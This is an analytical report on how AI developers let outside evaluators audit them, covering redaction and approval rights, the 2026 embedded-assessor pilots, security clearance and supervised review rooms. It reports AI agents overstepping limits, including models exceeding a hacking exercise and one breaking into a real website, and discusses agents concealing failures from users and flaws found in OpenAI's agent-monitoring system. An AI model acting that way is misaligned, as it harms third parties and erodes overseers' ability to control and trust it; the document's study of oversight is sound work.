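Suppose an auditor is studying a developer's monitoring system, which is meant to flag AI agents that hide mistakes from users. She tests it on a snapshot of an unreleased model, and it misses 38 of 100 cases. She then finds a memo, written two months before the previous model's release, in which the company's staff reported nearly the same failure rate. The executive who approved that release had received the memo. Her draft report includes all these findings, along with transcripts, a description of how the monitoring system works, and a quotation from the memo.

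Under terms like those in OpenAI's excerpts, the definition of confidential information covers every part of the finding. The 38 cases are outputs of an unreleased snapshot, the memo is information about the company's research, and the auditor's conclusion is her work product. She can't publish any of it without written approval, so she submits the draft.

The company can first delay the auditor's report without refusing anything, because the excerpts set no deadline for a reply. Security staff, lawyers and researchers may each want to review the draft, and after the auditor has answered their questions, they may reasonably ask to see the revised version. Universities that run trials for drug companies have long dealt with this problem by giving the sponsor a fixed period for review, commonly 30 to 60 days. A similar clause for AI audits could treat silence after the deadline as consent.

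Next, the company can remove the evidence. It asks her to cut the description of the monitoring system because an attacker could use it, and she agrees. It also objects to the figure of 38 because the snapshot is unreleased, and to the memo because it is an internal document. Each cut is defensible under the contract's definition of confidential information. Her finding is now only that the monitoring system had weaknesses and that the developer is working on them. That is true, but it omits the executive and any sign that the company knew about the problem before the release.

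Finally, the company can block publication by withholding approval. The excerpts make an exception for research based on released versions, so the auditor could repeat some of her tests on a public model. But she still needs approval to publish, and she can't test an internal monitoring system from outside. She also can't safely announce that the company stopped her report, because the approval clause is confidential.

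Narrower contract terms could prevent most of this. If the contract let the company redact only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, the company would have good grounds for removing the description of the monitoring system, weaker grounds for removing the figure, and almost none for removing the fact that the executive had read a warning. The auditor could paraphrase the memo without revealing anything technical.

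### The developers' case for control

Developers make a serious argument that the information that shows a risk is often the same information a rival wants. For example, rewarding a model for finishing long tasks might make it much better at research but also more inclined to conceal its failures. To show the danger, an auditor would have to explain what the company rewarded and how much the model improved, and a competitor reading that explanation would learn that the method works. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that such overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

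Embedded assessors make the problem harder because, if they get access similar to an employee's, they also learn what the company has tried and what it plans to do next. Developers impose strict confidentiality on employees, and Reuters noted that technology companies typically bar the firms they work with from sharing confidential information without consent. Anthropic and OpenAI are also seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible stock market listings, so a leaked research plan could cost their investors a great deal.

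The argument is strongest for training methods and unreleased products. It is much weaker for findings about who decided what, which make up most of what a governance audit produces. Companies can sometimes accept publication even when information is both commercially sensitive and relevant to safety. Anthropic let METR publish its employees' estimate of how much the company's best internal model sped up their work. That estimate bears directly on the risk of runaway AI development, and competitors would presumably have liked to know it too.

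### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies should let outside evaluators publish their main conclusions "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters anonymously that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as October 5. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by October 8.

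Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately characterise all of its discussions, but did not deny it outright. It said it had told evaluators it had already worked with that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with it.

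This distinction makes some sense, because a new evaluator hasn't yet shown that it can keep secrets and may misread what it sees. But the company could correct misunderstandings with a right to comment and protect secrets with a right to redact. A right of approval goes further, because it lets the company stop a report that is accurate and reveals nothing confidential. The approval requirement also applies to the evaluators least able to resist it, since new firms have the most to gain from being invited back. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said publicly how an evaluator stops being new. In September it named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but said that the details of what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings were not yet settled.

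OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This is better than the terms in the 2025 excerpts, under which OpenAI approved every publication, but how much better depends on the definition of confidential information. If the definition still includes everything the evaluator produces, OpenAI could remove nearly as much through redaction as it could by withholding approval. Reuters also saw a contract of a kind the companies already use with some evaluators, which can bar the evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

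### Publication terms in the November pilots

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one of the pilots that OpenAI announced in November 2026. The pilot is a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI uses to check whether its models deceive or manipulate people. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Transluce can state publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

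Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it isn't allowed to publish results on such models, so its public report will cover only released ones. This is a serious restriction because outsiders can't test an internal model themselves. Under these terms, the auditor in the earlier example couldn't have published her 38 cases while the model remained internal, however carefully she worded them. It is unclear from the published terms whether she could do so after OpenAI released the model.

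However, Transluce will give an unredacted version of its findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. In 2024 OpenAI gave this committee the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Managers can therefore keep a finding about an internal model from the public but not from the directors who are supposed to supervise them. If the committee reads that the monitoring system misses 38 cases in 100, it can ask how management has responded. A later governance auditor could request the committee's minutes to check whether it asked.

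The committee's copy doesn't help the public much by itself. Nobody has promised to publish the committee's response, and directors who think a redaction is excessive may prefer not to quarrel with management. Transluce can raise disputes about redactions or access with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives and the committee, and it can also approach the committee directly if that isn't enough. Every stage is inside OpenAI's structure. An outside arbitrator who could read the disputed passage would be more credible.

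Apollo's terms with OpenAI usefully distinguish a conclusion from the evidence for it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's announcement that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. According to UA.News, OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it could look bad, but may withhold it for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility.

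Under these terms, the auditor could probably publish her conclusion that the monitoring system misses many cases and add that OpenAI had removed the figures. Readers would then know that they had to take her conclusion on trust. The ban on redacting a finding because it is unfavourable is welcome but hard to enforce, since a company can nearly always point to something confidential in the evidence for a finding it dislikes.

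The pilots' terms are still clearly better than those METR and Redwood accepted for an earlier exercise. Between July 21 and August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received their full 61-page internal report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

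During some of those weeks, METR and Redwood were also investigating the Hugging Face attack, under terms that did let them tell readers about important redactions. Readers therefore can't infer a report's terms from who wrote it.

| Engagement | Who controls the text | What the developer can remove | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | OpenAI approves every publication | Anything confidential, including the tester's own results | No right to disclose removals in the excerpts |
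| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring system, summer 2026 | The evaluators, for a broad summary only | Sensitive information | Nothing independently |
| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face, August 2026 | The evaluators, after feedback from OpenAI | Non-public information beyond the general scope and terms | Whether removals were important to the conclusions |
| New evaluators at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic comments and approves | Not public | Not public |
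| Evaluators Anthropic already knows, October 2026 | The evaluator, by Anthropic's account | Varies by engagement | Varies by engagement |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | Apollo | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How removals affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | Transluce | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

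### What evaluators have asked for

Before these negotiations, evaluators had published their own demands in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets five conditions and comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of organisations that test AI systems. More than 100 people had signed it when it came out on September 18, and Reuters counted over 200 signatories in October, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Staff of METR and Transluce, which would benefit from the terms, also signed in a personal capacity.

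Evaluators should keep full editorial control and should disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. AI companies shouldn't own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. OpenAI states that it never makes payment depend on the results. For its pilot, Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends.

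Companies should bring in more than one evaluation organisation, with expertise in different risks, and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's employees. OpenAI has signed up four organisations. Publishing a disagreement with OpenAI's employees may be harder, because Apollo can't rely on what an employee tells it without proof or an attestation.

**Transparency.** The letter calls for narrower nondisclosure agreements and for evaluators to be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. It accepts only time-limited redactions that protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. It also says evaluators should have "prompt and unfiltered" contact with the company's board. Transluce's terms come fairly close to meeting the recommendation on board contact, because of the unredacted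 copy and the route to the committee. They fall short on redaction because "other non-public information" could include almost anything inside the company, and Transluce mentions no date on which a redaction would expire.

The time limit is one of the letter's best ideas. A company may have a good reason to hide a training method at first but none two years later, when every competitor uses it. If the redacted passages were published automatically unless the company renewed its objection, readers could eventually check whether the original redactions had been fair. An evaluator who expected that would also have a reason to argue harder against unfair redactions in the first place.

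Companies shouldn't punish an evaluator for using a reasonable method or reaching an unflattering conclusion. The letter calls for funding that would continue after a critical report and safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits. Transluce lists no such safeguard among its terms. Because Transluce takes no fee, OpenAI has less to threaten it with, but OpenAI still decides whether the broader assessment the two plan to hold in 2027 goes ahead.

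Evaluators should have the same access to relevant systems, data and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and should be able to talk to staff candidly and one to one. The letter makes exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

The letter has no legal force, but it cites an existing standard, AEF-1, as one example of how to turn such conditions into terms. AEF-1 is the forum's 19-page set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, with a checklist that evaluators can use to disclose how they worked. METR used it for its four-company assessment, and Transluce plans to use it for the OpenAI pilot. OpenAI said in November that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. This is true only in the narrow sense that no standard is specific to them, since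 AEF-1 covers outside evaluations in general.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from having it. It does require evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake. This would be relevant to Goodfire, one of the four organisations in OpenAI's pilots, because Anthropic invested in it in 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that no public information shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

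The checklist also has a question about whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but none about whether they recently left one or hope to join one. Bak-Coleman points out that an evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, and that METR could still correctly answer "No". To its credit, METR seems to have disclosed the talks itself, since he cites its disclosures. But a financial auditor who is considering a job with a client must leave that client's audit, and the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Both rules would be easy to add to AEF-1.

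These criticisms are more about who the evaluator is than what she can publish, but an evaluator with full editorial control may still soften a finding if she wants a job at the company. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is also head of governance at Transluce. Evaluators are therefore writing the rules for their own profession. Other professions began that way too, but this is still a reason to involve outsiders in the next version of the rules.

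### Pressure that no clause records

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with the influence a company gets from being able to grant or refuse future access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, similarly told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access, but "whether explicitly or implicitly, they know that it comes at a ...".

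The Hugging Face report is unusually frank about this pressure. METR (2026) included a "redaction summary statement" saying that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Every report of this kind should have such a statement, because it tells readers whether the missing material would have changed the result. The evaluators still decide what is important, however, and material that didn't matter to METR's questions about the agents might have mattered a great deal to someone asking about OpenAI's managers.

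OpenAI also influenced the report in ways other than redaction. Redwood Research disclosed that OpenAI gave other feedback on the draft, and that the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Some of this feedback was surely useful, since OpenAI knew its own systems better than investigators who had spent six days there. But most people will know the report only from its opening paragraphs, so they would miss a damaging fact that an evaluator moved from the summary to page 30, even if nothing was redacted.

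METR and Redwood praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage future invitations, which was reasonable because OpenAI had no obligation to let them in. That worry affected their editing, so readers can't tell how blunt the report would have been if the investigators had had a right to return. Publishing the first draft alongside the final one, with only the agreed redactions, would at least let readers see what changed after the company's comments.

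## Security-restricted records and the vetting of auditors

Even an auditor with full editorial control would leave some things out of her report, such as a working method for stealing a model's weights, which would help a criminal at least as much as it would help a reader check her conclusions. Developers restrict records like this even among their own staff, and a government decides who can read some records.

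A governance auditor usually needs to know only that a security control exists, that someone tested it properly, and whether it worked. The lab can withhold most of the test method, but how much, and for how long, depends on what a leak would let someone do.

### What the auditor needs from each kind of record

Records of how a company protects its model weights could help a thief plan a break-in. An auditor would ask how many people can copy the weights, when testers last tried to steal them, how far they got, and when the company fixed the problems they found. She also needs to know how long the testers had and whether they started with an employee's login, because a company could give them two days and no inside help, then truthfully report that the break-in failed. She doesn't need the weights themselves, a map of the network, the route the testers took, the alarms that caught them, or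 the names of the security suppliers, so the company can withhold these.

A vulnerability is most dangerous before the company fixes it. Until then, the auditor can wait for the technical details but needs the date someone reported it, its severity, the deadline for fixing it, and the name of whoever decided to leave it open. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a vulnerability before they publish it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix assessors' findings before publication. That is reasonable if the period has a fixed end. Otherwise, a company could keep a finding secret by never fixing the problem.

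In July 2025, OpenAI worked with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, to look for flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI found two that could have let an attacker take control of the agent's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, and both organisations described them publicly that September. Weaknesses in a model's refusals are harder to fix before disclosure, because retraining may block one trick but leave similar ones working.

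Results of biological and cyber tests can stay dangerous for years. For a biological test, the auditor needs the score, the threshold for concern, proof that the company set the threshold before it saw the score, and a record of what it then decided. She needs the questions and the model's answers only to check whether the test was too easy, which may require a biologist on her team to read them. Brundage and colleagues propose showing such material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest having AI systems summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. Someone would have to check those summaries, given the mistakes AI analysts made in the Hugging Face investigation.

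Many important facts about these tests and safeguards are safe to disclose. For example, Anthropic could disclose, without helping anyone build a weapon, that its biological filters had been off on its contractor platforms for nearly a year.

A developer may be willing to share a classified record with an auditor but have no right to. US law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as classified from the moment anyone creates it, so a model's answer could in principle be classified before any official has read it. The auditor needs to know which version of a model an agency tested, when, whether the agency asked for changes, and whether the company made them, but the agency may refuse to disclose even these facts.

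### How developers vet assessors

A company vets assessors to decide whether to trust them with its own records. Assessors who need to see government secrets need a government security clearance, which the company can't grant or waive. An assessor can pass either check without passing the other.

Transluce's terms for its pilot at OpenAI give the clearest public description of how an AI company vets auditors. Before approving the staff Transluce sends, OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. The published terms don't specify what would disqualify someone.

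OpenAI would have good reason to reject an assessor who was secretly consulting for a competitor, but "conflict of interest" could also cover a former employee who has criticised the company in public and who may know better than anyone where to look. A developer should have to give a reason for each rejection, and the audit report should include the number of people rejected, as Transluce will report the requests for access that OpenAI declines.

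Vetting should continue throughout an audit. OpenAI's general security terms for suppliers require a current list of everyone with access to its systems, reviews of that access at least quarterly, and removal of a person's credentials within one business day of their leaving or changing jobs. It isn't clear whether assessors work under these terms, but they would suit an audit well. Cool-off periods apply after the work ends.

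Two of OpenAI's testing partners each lost control of an evaluation, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would review how outsiders test its models. OpenAI (2026) described both incidents on August 4. The UK AI Security Institute gave AI agents internet access during a hacking exercise without clearly telling them how they could use it. The institute found 19 cases in which models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the exercise, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, a cybersecurity testing company, told models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration. The fictional target in one test happened to share its name with a real domain, and the model broke into the real website.

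OpenAI promised to review how it identifies risky evaluations, agrees on their scope, and sets expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and stopping a test. It did not announce stricter rules in that post or mention screening evaluators' staff. Screening probably wouldn't have prevented either incident, because the problems were in the instructions and the network settings, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone involved was untrustworthy.

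### Government clearance in the US and UK

In the United States, a person can apply for a security clearance only if a federal agency or a cleared contractor sponsors them. Investigators then examine their background. Their employer usually needs a facility clearance too, which also requires a sponsor. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency checks who owns the organisation, who runs it and whether it can protect secrets. Even with a clearance, a person can read a record only if its holder decides that they have a "need to know", meaning that they need it for authorised government work.

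Sponsorship and need to know may be the greatest obstacles for a private governance auditor. If a developer hires her to reassure the public, she isn't doing government work, however useful the audit would be, so a federal agency would have to want her to see the material.

She would also have to wait for a clearance. In late 2024, the fastest 90% of cases took an average of about eight months for Top Secret and four and a half months for Secret, according to US government figures, while Transluce's entire pilot lasts six weeks. The agency has reported reducing its backlog since then, so the wait may now be shorter.

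The British system is similar. A government department or an approved contractor sponsors the applicant, and United Kingdom Security Vetting carries out the checks. Regular access to secret material usually requires a Security Check, while the more intrusive Developed Vetting is for frequent, unsupervised access to top secret material. The agency has worked to targets of 25 days for a Security Check and 95 for Developed Vetting, but the National Audit Office found in 2023 that it had often missed them. A company that keeps secret government material on its own premises also needs a facility security clearance.

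Foreign auditors face further limits. The US normally clears only its own citizens, though in rare cases it allows a foreigner limited access. A foreign-owned company may have to give cleared Americans control of its classified work. Britain gives more weight to residence, and usually expects about five years in the UK for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, although departments can make exceptions. The two countries can recognise each other's clearances on shared projects, but the US can still mark a document as closed to all foreigners.

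A nonprofit can get a facility clearance, as the research organisation RAND has done, but RAND has had government contracts for decades. A small evaluator would need a security officer, cleared managers and a programme for detecting insider threats before it could read any classified documents.

### Classified tests of AI models

In October 2024, President Biden directed the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of AI models' ability to assist cyberattacks. He gave the Department of Energy the equivalent task for nuclear and radiological risks. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration was already testing Anthropic's Claude models in a top secret environment.

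The public has learned little about what those tests found, but in August 2025 Anthropic described one product of the partnership, a classifier that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from ordinary ones. The classifier was right about 96% of the time in preliminary tests. Anthropic tested it on artificial conversations. The nuclear agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for use outside a classified setting, but the public does not know what those signs are.

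Governments also publish some of their test results. Besides CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, the American and British AI safety institutes released joint findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

A private auditor could see the results of a classified test only if she had the right clearance and the agency accepted that she needed to see them. No governance auditor of an AI developer appears to have seen such results. She could more practically ask the agency for a short unclassified letter giving the model version, the test dates and whether the company dealt with the agency's concerns. She could then compare the dates with the release decision. If the agency refused, she would have to tell readers that she had relied on the company's account alone.

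### The Huawei centre

Britain has already tried giving security-cleared reviewers access to a company's most sensitive technical material. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Oxfordshire under an arrangement with the British government. The centre's staff had Developed Vetting clearance and examined the source code of equipment used in British networks. That code was a trade secret rather than a state secret, so government vetting helped protect commercial information, as company vetting does at AI developers.

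Huawei also owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff. In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that the company was in effect policing itself. The government set up an oversight board the following year. A senior official from the intelligence agency GCHQ chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telecoms industry. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year.

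In its first annual report, in 2015, the board concluded that the centre's work had sufficiently mitigated any risks to national security from Huawei's equipment. In July 2018 it could provide "only limited assurance" of this. (It meant the phrase in its ordinary sense, not as the accountants' term for a weaker type of audit conclusion.) One reason was that the centre couldn't confirm that the source code it had read was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software was too unreliable. The board again offered only limited assurance in March 2019 and reported no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before.

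These reports show how much a reviewer can publish without helping an attacker. In 2019 the board wrote that one product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library that needs regular security updates. That is strong evidence that Huawei managed its software badly, but an attacker couldn't learn how to break in from it. In 2020 the board disclosed that the centre had found a vulnerability of national significance the previous year, without giving the technical details.

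AI auditors will face the same problem with source code, which OpenAI listed among the resources assessors may receive, according to ITPro. An assessor who reads a monitoring system's code still has to establish that the company was running that version on the day of an incident.

The Huawei centre also had advantages that AI auditors lack. Its staff had years to learn the products, and the government behind them could bar the company from the market. In July 2020 Britain ordered telecoms companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, although the immediate reason was new American sanctions on Huawei's chip supply.

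### RUSI's framework for secure access

The most detailed public attempt to match security measures to evaluators' access is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, including people from AI companies. Google supported the project.

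They identify seven risks of letting outsiders in:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from knowledge of how the company built it
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- theft of an evaluator's credentials
- access that stays open after the work has ended

Hurel and colleagues rate each risk as low, medium or high for different kinds of access. They consider permission to alter a model's internals the most dangerous. Reading evaluation data and results is among the least dangerous overall, but they rate its risk of accidental exposure as high. The ratings rest largely on expert judgment, and the researchers call them indicative.

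The framework is designed for people who test models, so it has no ratings for access to board minutes, approval emails or incident files. A governance auditor mostly reads such documents and never needs to change a model, so most of her work should fall towards the safer end of the framework's scale. An incident file that describes an open vulnerability would be an exception.

The recommended controls include systems that block data exports, credentials that expire automatically, logs of each session, and an assessment of the evaluator's security before access begins. Evaluators would also have to tell the developer about certain dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours. For staff, Hurel and colleagues recommend security screening and access that varies with a person's clearance or the scope of the evaluation. They don't say what should disqualify someone or how a rejected evaluator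 could appeal.

When they wrote in May 2026, there was no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to these models. They mention Trusted Access for Cyber, an OpenAI programme that vets cybersecurity researchers before giving them more permissive models, but it doesn't cover other kinds of evaluation. They call for common terms for levels of access, shared rules for granting and revoking it, and systematic collection of data on real incidents. The data would be especially useful because there is so little evidence in the debate over auditors and leaks.

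### Whether more auditors mean more leaks

Developers argue, in part, that anyone with access might fall for a phishing email, lose a laptop or sell what they know. This is hard to dispute, but we can't infer from it how much risk a few auditors would add.

In the most relevant leak that Hurel and colleagues cite, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The leak shows that approving the recipients isn't enough to protect something they can copy. But a governance auditor wouldn't receive the weights, and she could read most records without taking a copy.

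Hurel and colleagues' other examples are less closely related to auditing. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. A contractor for Anthropic left a folder of guidance on fine-tuning the company's models open to anyone. Attackers stole access tokens from a chatbot supplier and used them to reach its customers' data. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that their examples don't necessarily involve evaluators and that some of the threats are hypothetical.

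No AI developer appears to have publicly reported that a safety evaluator leaked its secrets. This is only weak evidence that evaluators are safe, because few have had deep access and a company might not announce a leak. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI accused of mishandling sensitive information were its own employees.

The security risk of an audit probably depends less on the number of auditors than on what they take with them. A company with thousands of employees adds little risk by letting six assessors read incident files on its own devices in a supervised room. It adds much more if the assessors keep copies on their employer's server, especially if that server also holds files from three competitors. If the employer is a small nonprofit, a foreign intelligence service might then find it easier to attack than the four large companies.

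Requiring government clearance would reduce some of this risk, but it would also exclude many of the people best able to do the work. An excellent evaluator may be a foreign national or work for an organisation that no agency will sponsor. Many people who already have clearance work for defence contractors or used to work for the agencies that AI developers want as customers. With so few people to choose from, developers would be more likely to share an auditor, which already worries them.

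Clearance also restricts what an auditor can say. American rules generally bar contractors from releasing even unclassified information about a classified contract without prior review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a former CIA officer had published a book without the review he had agreed to. The Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from it, although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained nothing classified. In Britain, government contractors can be prosecuted under the Official Secrets Act for damaging disclosures about defence or intelligence. An auditor who has read a classified test may therefore need permission to publish a conclusion that an uncleared colleague could have reached from public sources.

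An audit team could limit these problems by having one or two cleared members read the classified results while everyone else worked without clearance. But the cleared members might be allowed to tell the lead auditor only that nothing they had read changed the team's conclusion. She would then have to decide whether to sign the opinion without being able to ask them why.

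## On-site review rooms and embedded assessors

Few of the records in a governance audit are classified, so a developer can usually decide how an outsider reads them. It can let the auditor read them under supervision on its premises and leave without a copy, or it can give the auditor a desk for weeks or months, with access to some of the systems its staff use. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed assessors in this second way, but OpenAI's assessors have since accepted terms that keep many of the restrictions of a supervised room.

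### A controlled review, step by step

No AI developer appears to have published rules for reading minutes or messages in a supervised room. Courts have long used such rooms in lawsuits where one company's experts need to read another's source code, and the federal court for Northern California has a model order describing how the rooms should work. OpenAI has run a similar room for a copyright lawsuit. In 2024 it agreed to let the suing authors' lawyers and experts inspect its training data at its San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection.

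Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an executive approved a release before or after he read a researcher's warning. She starts by requesting records in writing, perhaps every message and approval about the release from the two weeks before it. A written request lets the company check in advance whether the records contain legal advice or customers' data. It also reveals what she is looking into. If she asks only for the executive's messages from one afternoon, he may hear about it before she interviews him. She can disguise her interest by asking for a wider batch. But she can't request a record she doesn't know exists, so she should have a complete index first.

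The company then decides what to grant. Its lawyers and security staff can remove privileged passages or the details of an open vulnerability. This takes time, and someone with a stake in the answer may help decide. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators requested a much broader set of data, and eleven days later OpenAI agreed to supply most of a revised version. Audit terms should set a deadline for these decisions and require a written reason for each refusal.

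If the company agrees, the auditor reads the records in a supervised room or on a company device. The Californian order calls for a secured computer in a secured room, with no connection to the internet or other machines. OpenAI used comparable precautions in the summer of 2026, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test its system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but CNA reports that they had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises". These precautions make it hard to steal a whole archive. They also protect the company if someone later breaks into the auditor's own computer, because the files were never on it.

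How much the review room limits the auditor depends partly on the software. The Californian order requires the owner to provide code in a form that reviewers can reasonably search. If a developer gave her two weeks of messages as scanned pages, she would have to read all of them to find one warning. She also can't open her own files beside the company's, so it's harder to compare the executive's messages with her interview notes or with something a former employee gave her.

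The company's system will normally log each document the assessor opens and each search she runs. If a passage later appears in the press, the log helps to show who had read it. But it also shows in detail what she suspects, so managers who can read it will know whom to warn. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the measures under discussion in October 2026 included having a developer's employees observe embedded teams at work. The Californian order lets the owner watch reviewers only to make sure they don't record, copy or transmit the code. An AI developer could accept the same limit, and an outside firm could hold the log and open it only after a suspected leak.

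She can usually take away only her notes, and the rules may let her summarise a record but not copy it. This protects the text of a trade secret, but her question depends on exact words and times. "I have concerns about Friday" is a weaker warning than "don't release this on Friday", and a summary could easily blur the two. If the executive approved the release at 16:10 and the warning arrived at 16:40, she needs both times in her notes, since she may see the two records on different days. The Californian order lets reviewers request paper copies of limited portions of code when they reasonably need them for court filings or expert reports. A similar rule would let an auditor keep short extracts.

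An auditor who works on a company's machine also needs a backup of her unfinished work that the company can't alter. In November 2024, lawyers for the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* were using machines provided by OpenAI to search its training data for their clients' articles. They told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the lawyers had to redo a lot of the work. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the lawyers had requested.

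Before an auditor leaves the review room, someone reads her notes and removes anything she isn't allowed to keep. This catches honest mistakes, such as a copied line of code. But I expect most auditors to resent it more than any other part of the procedure, because their notes contain guesses, questions for the next interview and the names of people who have talked to them.

An auditor who knows that the company will read their notes may write less down. In litigation, work-product protection generally keeps a lawyer's notes from the other side, and a judge can settle disputes about them. An auditor can't count on either. Whoever checks the auditor's notes should therefore be outside the company's management, such as a law firm that both sides choose, and should look only for the types of information listed in the contract. The firm could also keep a sealed copy of the original pages, so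 that a later reviewer can see what it removed.

### View-only inspection of Chinese audit papers

Financial regulators have used view-only access in a dispute between the United States and China. The PCAOB inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the US, wherever those firms are based. For more than a decade, China did not give it full access to firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would end US trading in the affected companies' shares if the restrictions continued for three years.

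On August 26, 2022, the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry that let it choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its inspectors could see complete working papers, keep the information they needed, and interview anyone who had worked on the audits. View-only procedures applied to limited types of information, such as personal data. The Chinese securities regulator instead emphasized that the inspectors would obtain papers through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in the interviews.

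The PCAOB then tested the agreement by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to examine eight audits by two firms. In December it announced that it had obtained complete access. In inspection reports published in May 2023, it reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, even though its access to some material was view-only.

The view-only restriction did little damage because it covered a small part of the evidence and the inspectors had chosen the audits themselves. An AI developer could make every record view-only, pick the records itself, and give this much weaker arrangement the same name. The PCAOB could also have reported that China was obstructing it, with serious consequences for the Chinese companies, whereas AI developers invited embedded assessors voluntarily.

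### The September 2026 pledges

In September 2026, Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to control how fast they build more capable systems, and proposed embedded evaluators as the first step. Anthropic pledged to give them employee-level access. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to thezvi. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says Anthropic's version would let evaluators observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

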